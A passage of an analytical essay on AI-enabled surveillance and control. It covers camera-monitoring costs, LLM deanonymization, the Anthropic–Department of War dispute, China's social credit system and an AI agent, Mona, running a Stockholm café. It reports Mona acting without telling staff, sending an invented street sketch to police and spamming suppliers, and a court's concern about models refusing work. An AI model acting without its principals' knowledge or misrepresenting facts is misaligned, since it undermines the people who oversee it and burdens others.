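| second | $3,154 | $315 billion | 100% |
| 10 seconds | $315 | $31.5 billion | 80% |
| minute | $53 | $5.3 billion | 13% |
| 10 minutes | $5 | $0.5 billion | about 1% |

At these prices, cheap surveillance therefore can't be thorough, though even at the cheaper settings a person who walks past twenty cameras has a fair chance of appearing on one of them. The number of cameras is also uncertain. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google put the number at about 70 million in 2018. With that number, Patel's bill falls to about $22 billion.

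Patel's estimate covers only the cost of having the model read the pictures. If the model also wrote a 50-word note on each frame, and each token it wrote cost four times as much as one it read, the bill would rise by about a quarter. Storing the latest month of stills from every camera would cost roughly $600 million a year, assuming 100 kilobytes per still and two cents per gigabyte per month. The cost of transmission is harder to estimate because many cameras belong to shops and households and send their footage to a recorder on the premises. Somebody would have to connect these cameras, and their owners would have to agree or be compelled by law. Patel also leaves out the cost of the people who would follow up on what the model flagged.

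In another respect, he overestimates the cost. No sensible operator would pay to have a language model check an empty stairwell 8,640 times a day when a simple motion detector can discard most of the frames. Number-plate readers are much simpler software, and they are more useful for following cars than a written description of the traffic. A real system would probably use cheap software nearly everywhere and save the expensive model for the small share of pictures that needed interpretation.

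Today, the volume of processing would be a bigger obstacle than the money. Patel's scheme needs about 3.15 × 10^17 tokens a year for the cameras alone. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that outside developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in October 2026, or about 1.7 × 10^16 a year. The cameras would need almost 19 times as much, though Google's total is higher because this figure leaves out its own products. Developer traffic had grown by 40% in three months, and at that pace it would reach the volume Patel needs in a little over two years, if data centres could keep up.

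### Will it really get ten times cheaper every year?

Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut his $30 billion estimate to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He writes that by 2030, watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

Researchers disagree about how fast the price has fallen, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attributed only about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware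 and competition between sellers. Patel's tenfold is near the bottom of the first range and at the top of the second, so it is a reasonable estimate of the past fall.

It matters a great deal which figure one carries forward. Starting from $31.5 billion in 2026, the same work would cost the following in 2030:

| Yearly fall in price | Cost of the tokens in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | $390 million |
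| 5-fold | $50 million |
| 10-fold | $3.2 million |
| 50-fold | $5,000 |

The last row can't be right, because the chips and electricity needed to interpret 300 quadrillion tokens of video would cost more than a used car. Prices fall 50-fold in a year when a new ability starts out expensive and then becomes common, and that is unlikely to happen to the same ability four years running. The tests also consist mostly of questions about science, mathematics and programming, and the price of answering those could fall faster than the price of spotting a bicycle theft in video taken in the rain.

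Patel's conclusion holds even if tokens don't get ten times cheaper every year. If their price fell only threefold a year, the tokens would cost a few hundred million dollars by 2030, which is less than the storage. From then on, connections, storage and staff would make up most of the bill, and none of them is getting ten times cheaper every year. So interpretation will probably stop being the bottleneck, and how far monitoring goes will depend on the other three.

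### Putting a name to the picture

A model can detect that a woman in a red coat entered a pharmacy at 14:10 without identifying her. To name her, the operator needs a clear enough image of her face and a collection of labelled photographs to compare it with, such as a driving-licence database. Her car is easier to link to a name because its number plate is registered to a keeper. Her phone is easier still because she carries it nearly everywhere and keeps it at her address overnight. A government that wanted to follow people might therefore begin with phone records and use cameras as a supplement.

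People often rely on false names for protection online, but Ball describes how weak that protection has become. Someone who connects a social media account to a shop for a discount, or uses it once to log in to a delivery service, may have tied it to a real name and home address in a dataset that anyone can buy. Language models can also identify people from their writing alone. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that models could match pseudonymous accounts to their owners using personal details scattered across the owners' posts. In their best result, the system identified about two-thirds of the users, and nine in ten of its matches were correct. Older methods identified almost nobody at that accuracy.

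That is a real change, because an investigator would previously have needed hours for each account. But researchers can only test such a system on people whose identity they can check, and those people may well have left more clues than a careful user would. Someone who posts rarely and never mentions a job or a town is still hard to find this way. Most people aren't that careful, though, and they can't take back what they have posted over the past ten years.

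### A thousand targets among 330 million people

Suppose a government overcomes all of this and builds a system to find 1,000 terrorists in a population of 330 million. The system catches 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else.

Suppose a system screens 330 million people, 1,000 of whom are terrorists. If it flags 99% of the terrorists and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 990 terrorists and about 330,000 innocent people, or about 333 innocent people for each terrorist. If each of these roughly 331,000 flags takes an investigator one day to check, the list will keep 1,500 investigators busy for a year.

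Even good software would flag mostly innocent people, because terrorists are so rare. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only three in every million innocent people. A second test with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. It would leave 980 terrorists and 330 innocent people flagged, so three-quarters of the flags would be right. In practice the mistakes overlap. A chemistry teacher who buys unusual substances and travels to a conflict zone to see his family will look suspicious on both tests, for the same innocent reasons.

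This arithmetic is a good argument against mass surveillance as a way to find terrorists, and the NSA's meagre results are consistent with it. It offers much less protection against a government that wants to frighten its critics, because critics are far more common than terrorists. If a million people went to a protest and the government wants to identify them all, the same system will flag 990,000 of them and about 329,000 other people, so about 75% of the flags will be correct. The mistakes also do the government little harm, because most of the harm falls on the innocent person, who may lose a job or spend a night in a cell. The mistakes may even help the government, since people who have seen a neighbour arrested by mistake will keep away from anything that looks like a protest.

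A state that monitors everybody still needs someone to make the arrests. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang, in western China. The app drew on checkpoints, cameras and home visits, and flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. This surveillance was severe and very labour-intensive. Large numbers of police and officials collected the information by hand, questioned the people on the lists, sent some of them to camps and staffed the camps. AI could have made the lists cheaper to produce, but the state would still have needed the staff, or machines able to replace them.

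### What may a government buy?

Patel overstates the case in writing that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, a phone company or an email provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded, and agencies have taken the view that they may buy similar records, as any advertiser can. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location data. According to Freedom Bunker, the agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that its staff had searched purchased data for Americans in five investigations over the previous two and a half years, each time without going to a judge. Five investigations do not amount to mass surveillance, but they show that the agency thought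 it needed no judge's permission, and that reasoning would allow any number of searches.

This is the background to the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to a speaker at the Hoover Institution, the department agreed in the summer of 2025 to a contract worth up to $200 million that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" instead, but Anthropic wanted to keep both exceptions.

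In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objected that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anybody's life. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

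According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell called illegal. One side was refusing to allow something the other said it would not do, partly because they meant different things by surveillance. Using an AI model to analyze purchased data on millions of people might well count as a lawful purpose, and an official could sincerely deny that it was mass surveillance. Patel makes the same point about the phone record collection that Snowden revealed. The law let the NSA collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the agency decided that every phone record in the country was relevant.

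The government has a better argument about who should be in charge. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk in war even if it doesn't intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. Patel, who sides with Anthropic, largely accepts this, and says he would probably have turned the deal down in the Defense Secretary's place. He objects to the government's later decision to punish the company.

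It did so by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars a company from defence contracts and its products from other contractors' defence work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

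The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the two laws set different tests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires the supplier to have a bad motive, which nobody had shown, while the Washington majority read the second as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that in practice the government needed to win only one of the two cases, and contractors who rely on Claude in defence work remain exposed.

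The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials backed the request a week later, warning that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Emil Michael, the Department of War's technology chief,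 said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Whoever wins, the courts will have decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, but not whether it may buy records of millions of people's movements and have AI interpret them. A supplier's refusal is also a weak long-term safeguard. Patel expects that by 2028 anyone will be able to download a model good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and a government with such a model would not need a supplier's permission. If Americans want a lasting limit on this kind of monitoring, it will probably have to come from a law about the data.

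The European Union's AI Act restricts particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The ban covers companies as well as governments. The Act also forbids anyone to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or camera footage. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

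These bans would make Patel's scheme illegal for a European police force if it identified people by their faces as they walked by. But the Act does not apply to national security, which is where a government is most likely to place such a programme. It also regulates, but does not ban, searching for a face in footage the police already have. If a city keeps a month of recordings, it may make little difference to people whether the police identify them live or look them up the next morning.

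### What China's social credit system actually does

Europeans who discuss social scoring usually have China in mind. Rogier Creemers, in *China's Social Credit System: An Evolving Practice of Control* (2018), and Vincent Brussee, in *Social Credit* (2023), both found that the Chinese system is a loose collection of government databases, blacklists and local experiments. China has no national score for individuals, and much of the system concerns companies, such as whether they pay their taxes and meet food safety rules. This is quite different from the common picture, in which the state gives each citizen a single number, AI recalculates it from cameras and purchases, and people whose number falls too low lose the right to travel.

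Two things seem to have contributed to the misunderstanding. One is Sesame Credit, a voluntary scoring scheme from an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba. It works much like a loyalty programme, but foreign reporters mistook it for a government score. The other is a set of city trials. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for things like volunteering and lost some for things like traffic offences. Local officials recorded much of this by hand, and most residents of other cities never had a score.

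China's travel bans do exist, and they apply to people on a list published by the courts. The list names people who could obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but have not. They can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains until they comply. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. This is control by the definition used here, since the traveller can't simply refuse it. It requires no AI and hardly any monitoring, because ticket offices only have to check buyers' names against the list.

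There is still reason to worry about surveillance in China. The state runs an enormous camera network, and its police have shown in Xinjiang what they can do with information. But social credit is poor evidence that a government already runs a whole society through an AI score. It better supports the more mundane worry that once people need an identity number to buy a ticket, a government can use very simple software to shut them out of ordinary life.

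Social credit also appears to be popular in China. Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users and reported in 2019 that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Some respondents may have been guarded in their answers. But many probably valued a system that promised to punish fraudsters and sellers of bad food, whom the courts had often failed to punish.

### The case for more surveillance

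People who want more surveillance usually want it to reduce crime. Criminologists broadly agree that a high chance of being caught deters people more than a harsh sentence does. If cameras made it nearly certain that the police would identify a burglar, there would be fewer burglaries, and the courts could give the remaining burglars lighter sentences. Footage also clears innocent suspects. The people who suffer most from crime tend to live in poor neighbourhoods and can't pay for private guards.

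On this view, the problem with today's cameras is that hardly anyone watches the footage. Ball says this of London, where cameras are everywhere but someone whose bicycle is stolen can rarely get anyone to check the recording. AI could check it within minutes.

Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies in 2019 and found that camera schemes reduced crime by about 13% compared with similar areas without them. The schemes worked best in car parks, and they worked better where somebody actively watched the screens. They had no significant effect on violent crime, some of which, such as a drunken fight outside a bar, may happen whoever is watching. Since AI would in effect watch every screen, it might reduce crime more than the older schemes did, though the review doesn't show how much more.

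Opponents can reply that if preventing assaults justifies cameras in the street, it also justifies them in homes, where a great deal of violence happens, unless there is some other reason to keep them out. A government that gains powers by promising to end disorder may also benefit if some disorder remains, and whatever it builds will pass to its successors, who may define crime differently.

I don't think the two sides disagree as much as they seem to, because most of the benefit in these studies came from particular places. A car park can have well-watched cameras that delete their footage after a week and connect a face to a name only if someone reports a theft. That would give its users most of the protection that Piza and colleagues measured, without the access and linking that let someone follow one woman from the car park to the pharmacy and home again.

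## What would it take for AI to run the food supply?

Monitoring a household does not give anyone control over what it eats. To run the food supply, AI would have to do the job competently, and people or machines would have to grow, pack and carry food on its instructions. Software and machines already do more of this work than most shoppers realise, though unevenly. Sliced bread is a useful example to follow from field to kitchen because so few people handle it on the way.

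### A loaf of bread

On a large wheat farm, satellite guidance steers the tractor, and software uses soil maps and past harvests to calculate how much seed and fertiliser each part of a field needs. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large American crop farms used automatic steering in 2023. The farmer still chooses what to plant and when to sell, rides in the cab, and climbs out when something jams. Crops can also be grown with nobody in the field. In 2017, engineers at Harper Adams University in England grew and harvested 4.5 tonnes of barley on one hectare without anyone entering it, though probably at a far higher cost per tonne than ordinary barley.

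Wheat suits machines because a combine harvester can cut a whole field at once and the grain doesn't bruise. Strawberries are much less suited to machines because they bruise easily and neighboring berries ripen on different days. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Department of Labor approved about 385,000 seasonal farm jobs for foreign workers, many of which involved picking fruit and vegetables by hand.

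In flour mills, sensors measure the grain and flour, and software adjusts the rollers. Some mills run through the night with nobody on the floor. An industrial bakery mixes, proves, bakes, slices and bags bread on one continuous line. People clean and repair the line and adjust the recipe when flour from a new harvest behaves differently. Smaller bakeries automate much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more than 200,000 bakers, many of them in supermarkets and small shops.

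Planning software assigns loaves to lorries and sets the order of their stops, but a person nearly always drives. The Bureau counts about 2.2 million drivers of heavy lorries in the United States. In spring 2025, Aurora, which makes self-driving systems, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with the driver's seat empty. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. Delivery is also harder to automate than motorway driving, because somebody has to reverse up to the shop, find whoever has the key and wheel the trays inside.

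Warehouses come closest to running without people. Software chooses where each pallet goes, and robots store and fetch it. Walmart said in late 2025 that about 60% of its US stores were getting some of their goods from automated distribution centres. But that November, Kroger, another large US grocer, said it would close three of its robotic warehouses and take a charge of about $2.6 billion on its automated network. These warehouses prepared home deliveries, and nearby customers placed too few orders to pay for the machinery. Kroger moved more of the work back to people picking orders from shop shelves.

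Software has been proposing shops' daily orders for years. In a 2010 study, Karel van Donselaar and colleagues examined how this worked in five supermarkets of one chain, using data on 19,417 product-store combinations. Store managers regularly changed the program's orders, mainly by moving deliveries from busy days to quiet ones. They had good reason to, because the program tracked stock but ignored the work of unpacking it, and crates in the aisles get in the way when a shop is busy. Unpacking is still done by hand, and nearly 3 million Americans have jobs stocking shelves and filling orders in shops and warehouses.

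Software may now act as the customer too. Meta launched its assistant Muse in Britain in late November 2026, according to 24 Канал's *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах, і власники повертаються до телефонів* (2026). Meta had first made deals with Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and other companies that let Muse use their websites and apps. Some London restaurateurs, annoyed by bots that book tables, are going back to taking bookings by phone.

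The home kitchen has changed least. Americans spend about 40 minutes a day on average preparing food and clearing up, according to the government's time-use survey, and a toaster automates only the timing. Companies have more scope to automate restaurants and canteens. Food eaten away from home accounted for 58.9% of US food spending in 2024, according to the Department of Agriculture.

Programs make many of the decisions about quantities, timing and routes throughout this supply chain. But each program is narrow, they belong to dozens of separate companies, and none of them controls the whole chain. People keep it running by noticing that the bread hasn't come, ringing another bakery, or deciding to start selling soup in October.

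### An AI manager in Stockholm

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In 2026 it tested an agent called Mona on this kind of managerial work. The company found premises in Stockholm's Vasastan district and, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports, gave Mona the lease, some starting capital and the task of running a café profitably. Mona went live on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026), and first ran on Google's Gemini model.

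AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona's short instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Human baristas would make and serve the coffee. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes this arrangement as having no human "decision-makers".

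Mona did well at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also designed the menu, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone, Euronews (2026) reports. About 30 people applied. Mona passed over applicants with doctorates and chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

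The hardest obstacle was proving identity. Many Swedish businesses ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year fixed-price contract with Vattenfall, which didn't require BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest electricity. Mona also applied for an outdoor seating permit on the police website, which didn't require BankID either. It submitted a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision.

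The day-to-day ordering went much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, including 6,000 napkins and nine litres of coconut milk.

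Mona repeatedly got bread orders wrong. On some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. AP quotes Andon as attributing this to the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona no longer had a record of it to work from. Supermarket programs avoid this problem by keeping a running count of what is on the shelf.

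### Where the money went

The café took 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, according to a post by the commentator Sensemaker. In mid-May, the trade publication PYMNTS ran a favorable article, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But AP reported that month that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on one-off setup costs.

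In June, a screen in the café showed that Mona was down to 18,486 kronor from a starting stake of 300,000 (about $28,000). It is unclear why this stake is larger than the budget AP reported. According to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 under Gemini. The $29,000 difference is close to the larger stake.

Before that June visit, Andon had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how another model would run the place. ynet reports that the new model paid more attention to costs and ordered less. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona had been flexible before and now checked stock down to the last box. It would ask why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them any. When the visiting reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there were none because Mona hadn't ordered them. It also booked an event for 150 people without telling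 the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key and nowhere to leave the boxes.

Andon later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), but a visitor in November found an empty food cabinet. The café had been throwing away unsold pastries over the summer, so Mona stopped buying fresh food and kept only one snack, a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that lasts for weeks at room temperature. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

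The textbook solution to the newsvendor problem avoids this mistake. Suppose a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 35. The café loses 25 kronor of profit for each bun it is short and 10 kronor for each bun left over. The most profitable order covers demand on 25/(25+10) of days, or about 71%. A well-run café should therefore have leftover buns on most evenings. Mona stocked no buns, which is the only way to guarantee no waste.

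*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If the average customer spends 60 kronor, ten sales bring in 600 kronor a day, compared with more than 3,000 in the first fortnight.

### How much can one café show?

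As of 2026, a general-purpose AI agent can evidently handle the permits, contracts and hiring for a small food business with only occasional human help.

The losses are harder to interpret. Many new cafés lose money, and Andon had no similar café with a human manager for comparison. The experiment also doesn't show which model was the better manager, because Gemini had the opening weeks, when the novelty brought people in, and its successors had only what was left of the budget. The token bill is also little guide to what larger businesses would pay. Mona has to check the accounts and answer suppliers whether ten people come in or three hundred, so tokens would be a very small share of a busy café's costs.

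It is also unclear how much credit Mona deserves for keeping the café open. Staff bought pastries at a supermarket when Mona missed the bakery's deadline, and one employee quoted by ynet said Mona would have had great difficulty without him there to put things right. But Andon may have made the job needlessly hard. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), the Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko blames the instructions more than the AI, because Andon told it to run a café without setting proper limits.

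Other companies set limits on their AI. Joud Cafe, a chain in the United Arab Emirates, is putting an agent called Adonis into its 15 branches to spot problems and report them to managers, who still make all the operating decisions. Entrepreneur Middle East's *FATKID Partners with Joud Cafe to Deploy its AI Agent, Adonis* reports that each automated task starts with human approval and runs on its own only after it has proved reliable. This comes from the supplier's announcement, so it isn't evidence that Adonis works well. But it suggests a more likely way for AI to take over a food business than Andon's, because a chain that lets AI take on one task at a time may eventually let it run everything.

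Andon isn't a neutral observer either. Its main business is testing AI models for the companies that make them, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Both an impressive café and a very bad one therefore bring it useful attention. It could also afford to keep a failing café open, which an ordinary owner with 18,486 kronor left could not. The programmer Simon Willison objects that the experiment took up other people's time. The police had to deal with an invented sketch, and suppliers got several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona wanted to undo an order. He thinks a human should approve anything an agent sends to people who haven't agreed to take part.

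The café is fairly reassuring evidence about control, because customers who found no lunch there bought it somewhere else. An empty food cabinet would be much more serious in the only shop for thirty miles, or in a chain with the same AI manager in every branch. It is also unsettled who would be responsible for any harm. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

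### Who sets the price of eggs?

A seller can limit what people eat through its prices, without refusing to serve anyone. If a household has $115 for the week's shopping and a program prices the basket at $124, the household has to put something back.

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning economic policy group, tested prices on Instacart, the American grocery delivery service. They had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same products from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time. Almost three-quarters of the products were offered at more than one price. The gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, volunteers saw prices from $3.99 to $4.79 for the same dozen eggs.

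Whole baskets varied in price by about 7%, because a shopper who paid more for eggs might pay less for cereal. The two organisations calculated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 extra a year. That is close to a worst case, since a family would pay that much more only if its basket was always among the more expensive ones.

Instacart replied that the shops had chosen to run these tests, that it assigned the prices at random, and that it used no personal data to set them. The volunteers' results can't confirm or refute this, because they show what each person paid but not why. Instacart ended all such price tests on 22 December, two weeks after the report came out. No individual shopper could have discovered the tests, since each saw only one price and it looked like any other.

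New York had already passed a law on personalised prices, which took effect in November 2025 after a court rejected a challenge from a retailers' association. Sellers must tell customers: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Maryland went further in 2026 and banned large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge someone more, with exceptions for things like loyalty schemes. If Instacart's account is right, neither law would have stopped it from charging shoppers different amounts for the same eggs in its tests, because setting prices at random requires no personal data.

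Physical shops could change prices just as easily, now that many have electronic shelf labels. Ioannis Stamatopoulos and colleagues studied five years of data from an American grocery chain and reported in 2025 that the labels had made almost no difference. Before the chain installed them, about one product in 20,000 had a brief price rise on any given day, and afterwards the figure was barely higher. The chain could have raised ice cream prices on hot afternoons but chose not to, perhaps because it feared that customers would notice and go elsewhere. That restraint depends on customers having another shop to go to, and on that shop not using the same pricing program.

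### Could one system coordinate all of it?

People who fear AI running the food supply usually imagine a single system deciding what farmers grow and who gets the food, rather than many companies each using their own software. Economists have argued about whether this kind of central planning could work since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state without market prices could not calculate what anything was worth.

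Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of the objection in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A farmer knows that the bottom field floods, and a driver knows that a certain lorry can take two more pallets. Much of this goes out of date within hours, and much is lost when someone turns it into statistics. A central planner would therefore work from a summary that leaves out the details that matter.

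Prices avoid the problem because people can act on them without knowing the reasons behind them. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why. Similarly, a drought in Kansas raises the price of flour in Ohio, and a baker there makes smaller rolls without having read about the drought.

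The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that computers had answered this objection. In an essay published in 1967, he proposed to put the economy's equations into one and have the solution in less than a second. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, checked how plausible this was in a 2012 essay, "In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You". Suppose that a planner has to choose n quantities, such as how many loaves to bake, subject to m limits, such as the amount of flour available. With good standard methods, the time needed to find the best plan grows in proportion to

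(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/h)

where h is the error that the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows in step with the number of goods, the time grows roughly as n^3.5. Twice as many goods then take about 11 times as long.

Shalizi starts from 12 million goods, roughly the number in the Soviet economy. Good software could handle a problem of that size in minutes, and he generously assumes that it will take one second. The time then grows as follows:

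| Number of goods | Time to find the best plan |
|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 second |
| 120 million | 53 minutes |
| 1.2 billion | 4 months |
| 12 billion | 1,000 years |

Twelve billion is a plausible number of goods because a plan has to count the same product separately for each place and day. Bread in Boston on Monday is no use to someone in Denver on Friday. Groceries alone come close to that number. The United States has about 45,000 supermarkets, each with around 30,000 products, so deciding how much of each product to send to each shop on each day of one week means choosing about 9.5 billion quantities. At Shalizi's speed, that would take more than 400 years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan for only about seven times as many goods in the same time.

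This is a strong argument against a perfect plan, but feeding people doesn't require one. The bread supply in Boston has almost no effect on the supply in Denver, so a planner could split the problem into thousands of small ones and accept some waste where they affect each other. Newer methods are also much faster and only slightly less accurate, and Google researchers have used one on problems far larger than standard software could handle. Walmart already plans deliveries to thousands of shops every day, partly because it buys and sells at market prices, which give it outside information that a single planner for the whole economy would have to get some other way.

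No improvement in computers would resolve Shalizi's other objection. Before a program can find the best plan, somebody has to decide what counts as best, including how many loaves a punnet of strawberries is worth and whether a hospital should come before a school. In a market, the answers depend partly on who has money, which many people find unfair. A central system would need an answer for every good, and whoever supplied the answers would have enormous power over everyone else.

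Hayek's own objection was about knowledge more than arithmetic, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025) that AI may weaken it. AI can turn know-how that once existed only in someone's head into data that a company can store and move, and it can process far more of that data than the people in a head office could. Both changes remove reasons for leaving decisions with the person on the spot.

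They also consider who owns the equipment. A baker who knows things nobody else knows has a good reason to own her oven, because another owner could take most of what her knowledge earns, leaving her little incentive to use it well. Once software holds that knowledge, one company can own both the software and the ovens. The company then needs her judgement less, and it may be profitable for one firm to own and run a hundred bakeries. Decisions and bargaining power then shift from individual bakers to the central firm.

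The supermarket managers in van Donselaar's study are a small example of how this could happen. They overruled the ordering program because they knew something about Saturdays that it didn't account for. The researchers worked out from the managers' changes what they were considering, and built that knowledge into a better program.

Even with full access to the café's accounts, Mona lacked information as basic as whether there was a stove until somebody provided it. Better sensors and record-keeping would fix that problem, but new details like this turn up every day, and people who expect to lose influence by sharing what they know have good reason not to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is also theoretical, and they predict larger, more centralised firms rather than a single system for everybody, though that may not reassure people who depend on one of three giant grocers.

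### When the ordering system stops

Food companies already depend heavily on software that has little to do with AI. United Natural Foods distributes groceries to more than 30,000 locations in North America and is the main supplier to Whole Foods. On 5 June 2025 it found intruders in its network and shut down some of its systems, including those that shops ordered through. The company still had food, lorries and drivers, but it could no longer reliably tell what each shop needed or deliver it, and within days Whole Foods had gaps on its shelves. The disruption also affected 53 grocery stores on US military bases.

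Staff worked around the failure by hand where they could, and some shops turned to other distributors. The company had restored its main systems by 26 June. It estimated that the attack had cost it between $350 million and $400 million in sales, which is four or five days' worth in a normal year. The workarounds replaced only part of the company's normal service, and they relied on employees who still knew how to fill an order without the computer and on competitors unaffected by the failure.

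The attack shows that somebody can interrupt the food supply while physically controlling very little of it. The attackers had no lorries, warehouses or shop staff, but they emptied shelves by disrupting the software that connected them. The operator of such a system could cut off supplies far more precisely, down to a single shop, and would not have to break in. The attack did not cause large-scale hunger, and it is not evidence that AI could manage a food distributor.

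## What would it take for AI to run people's work?

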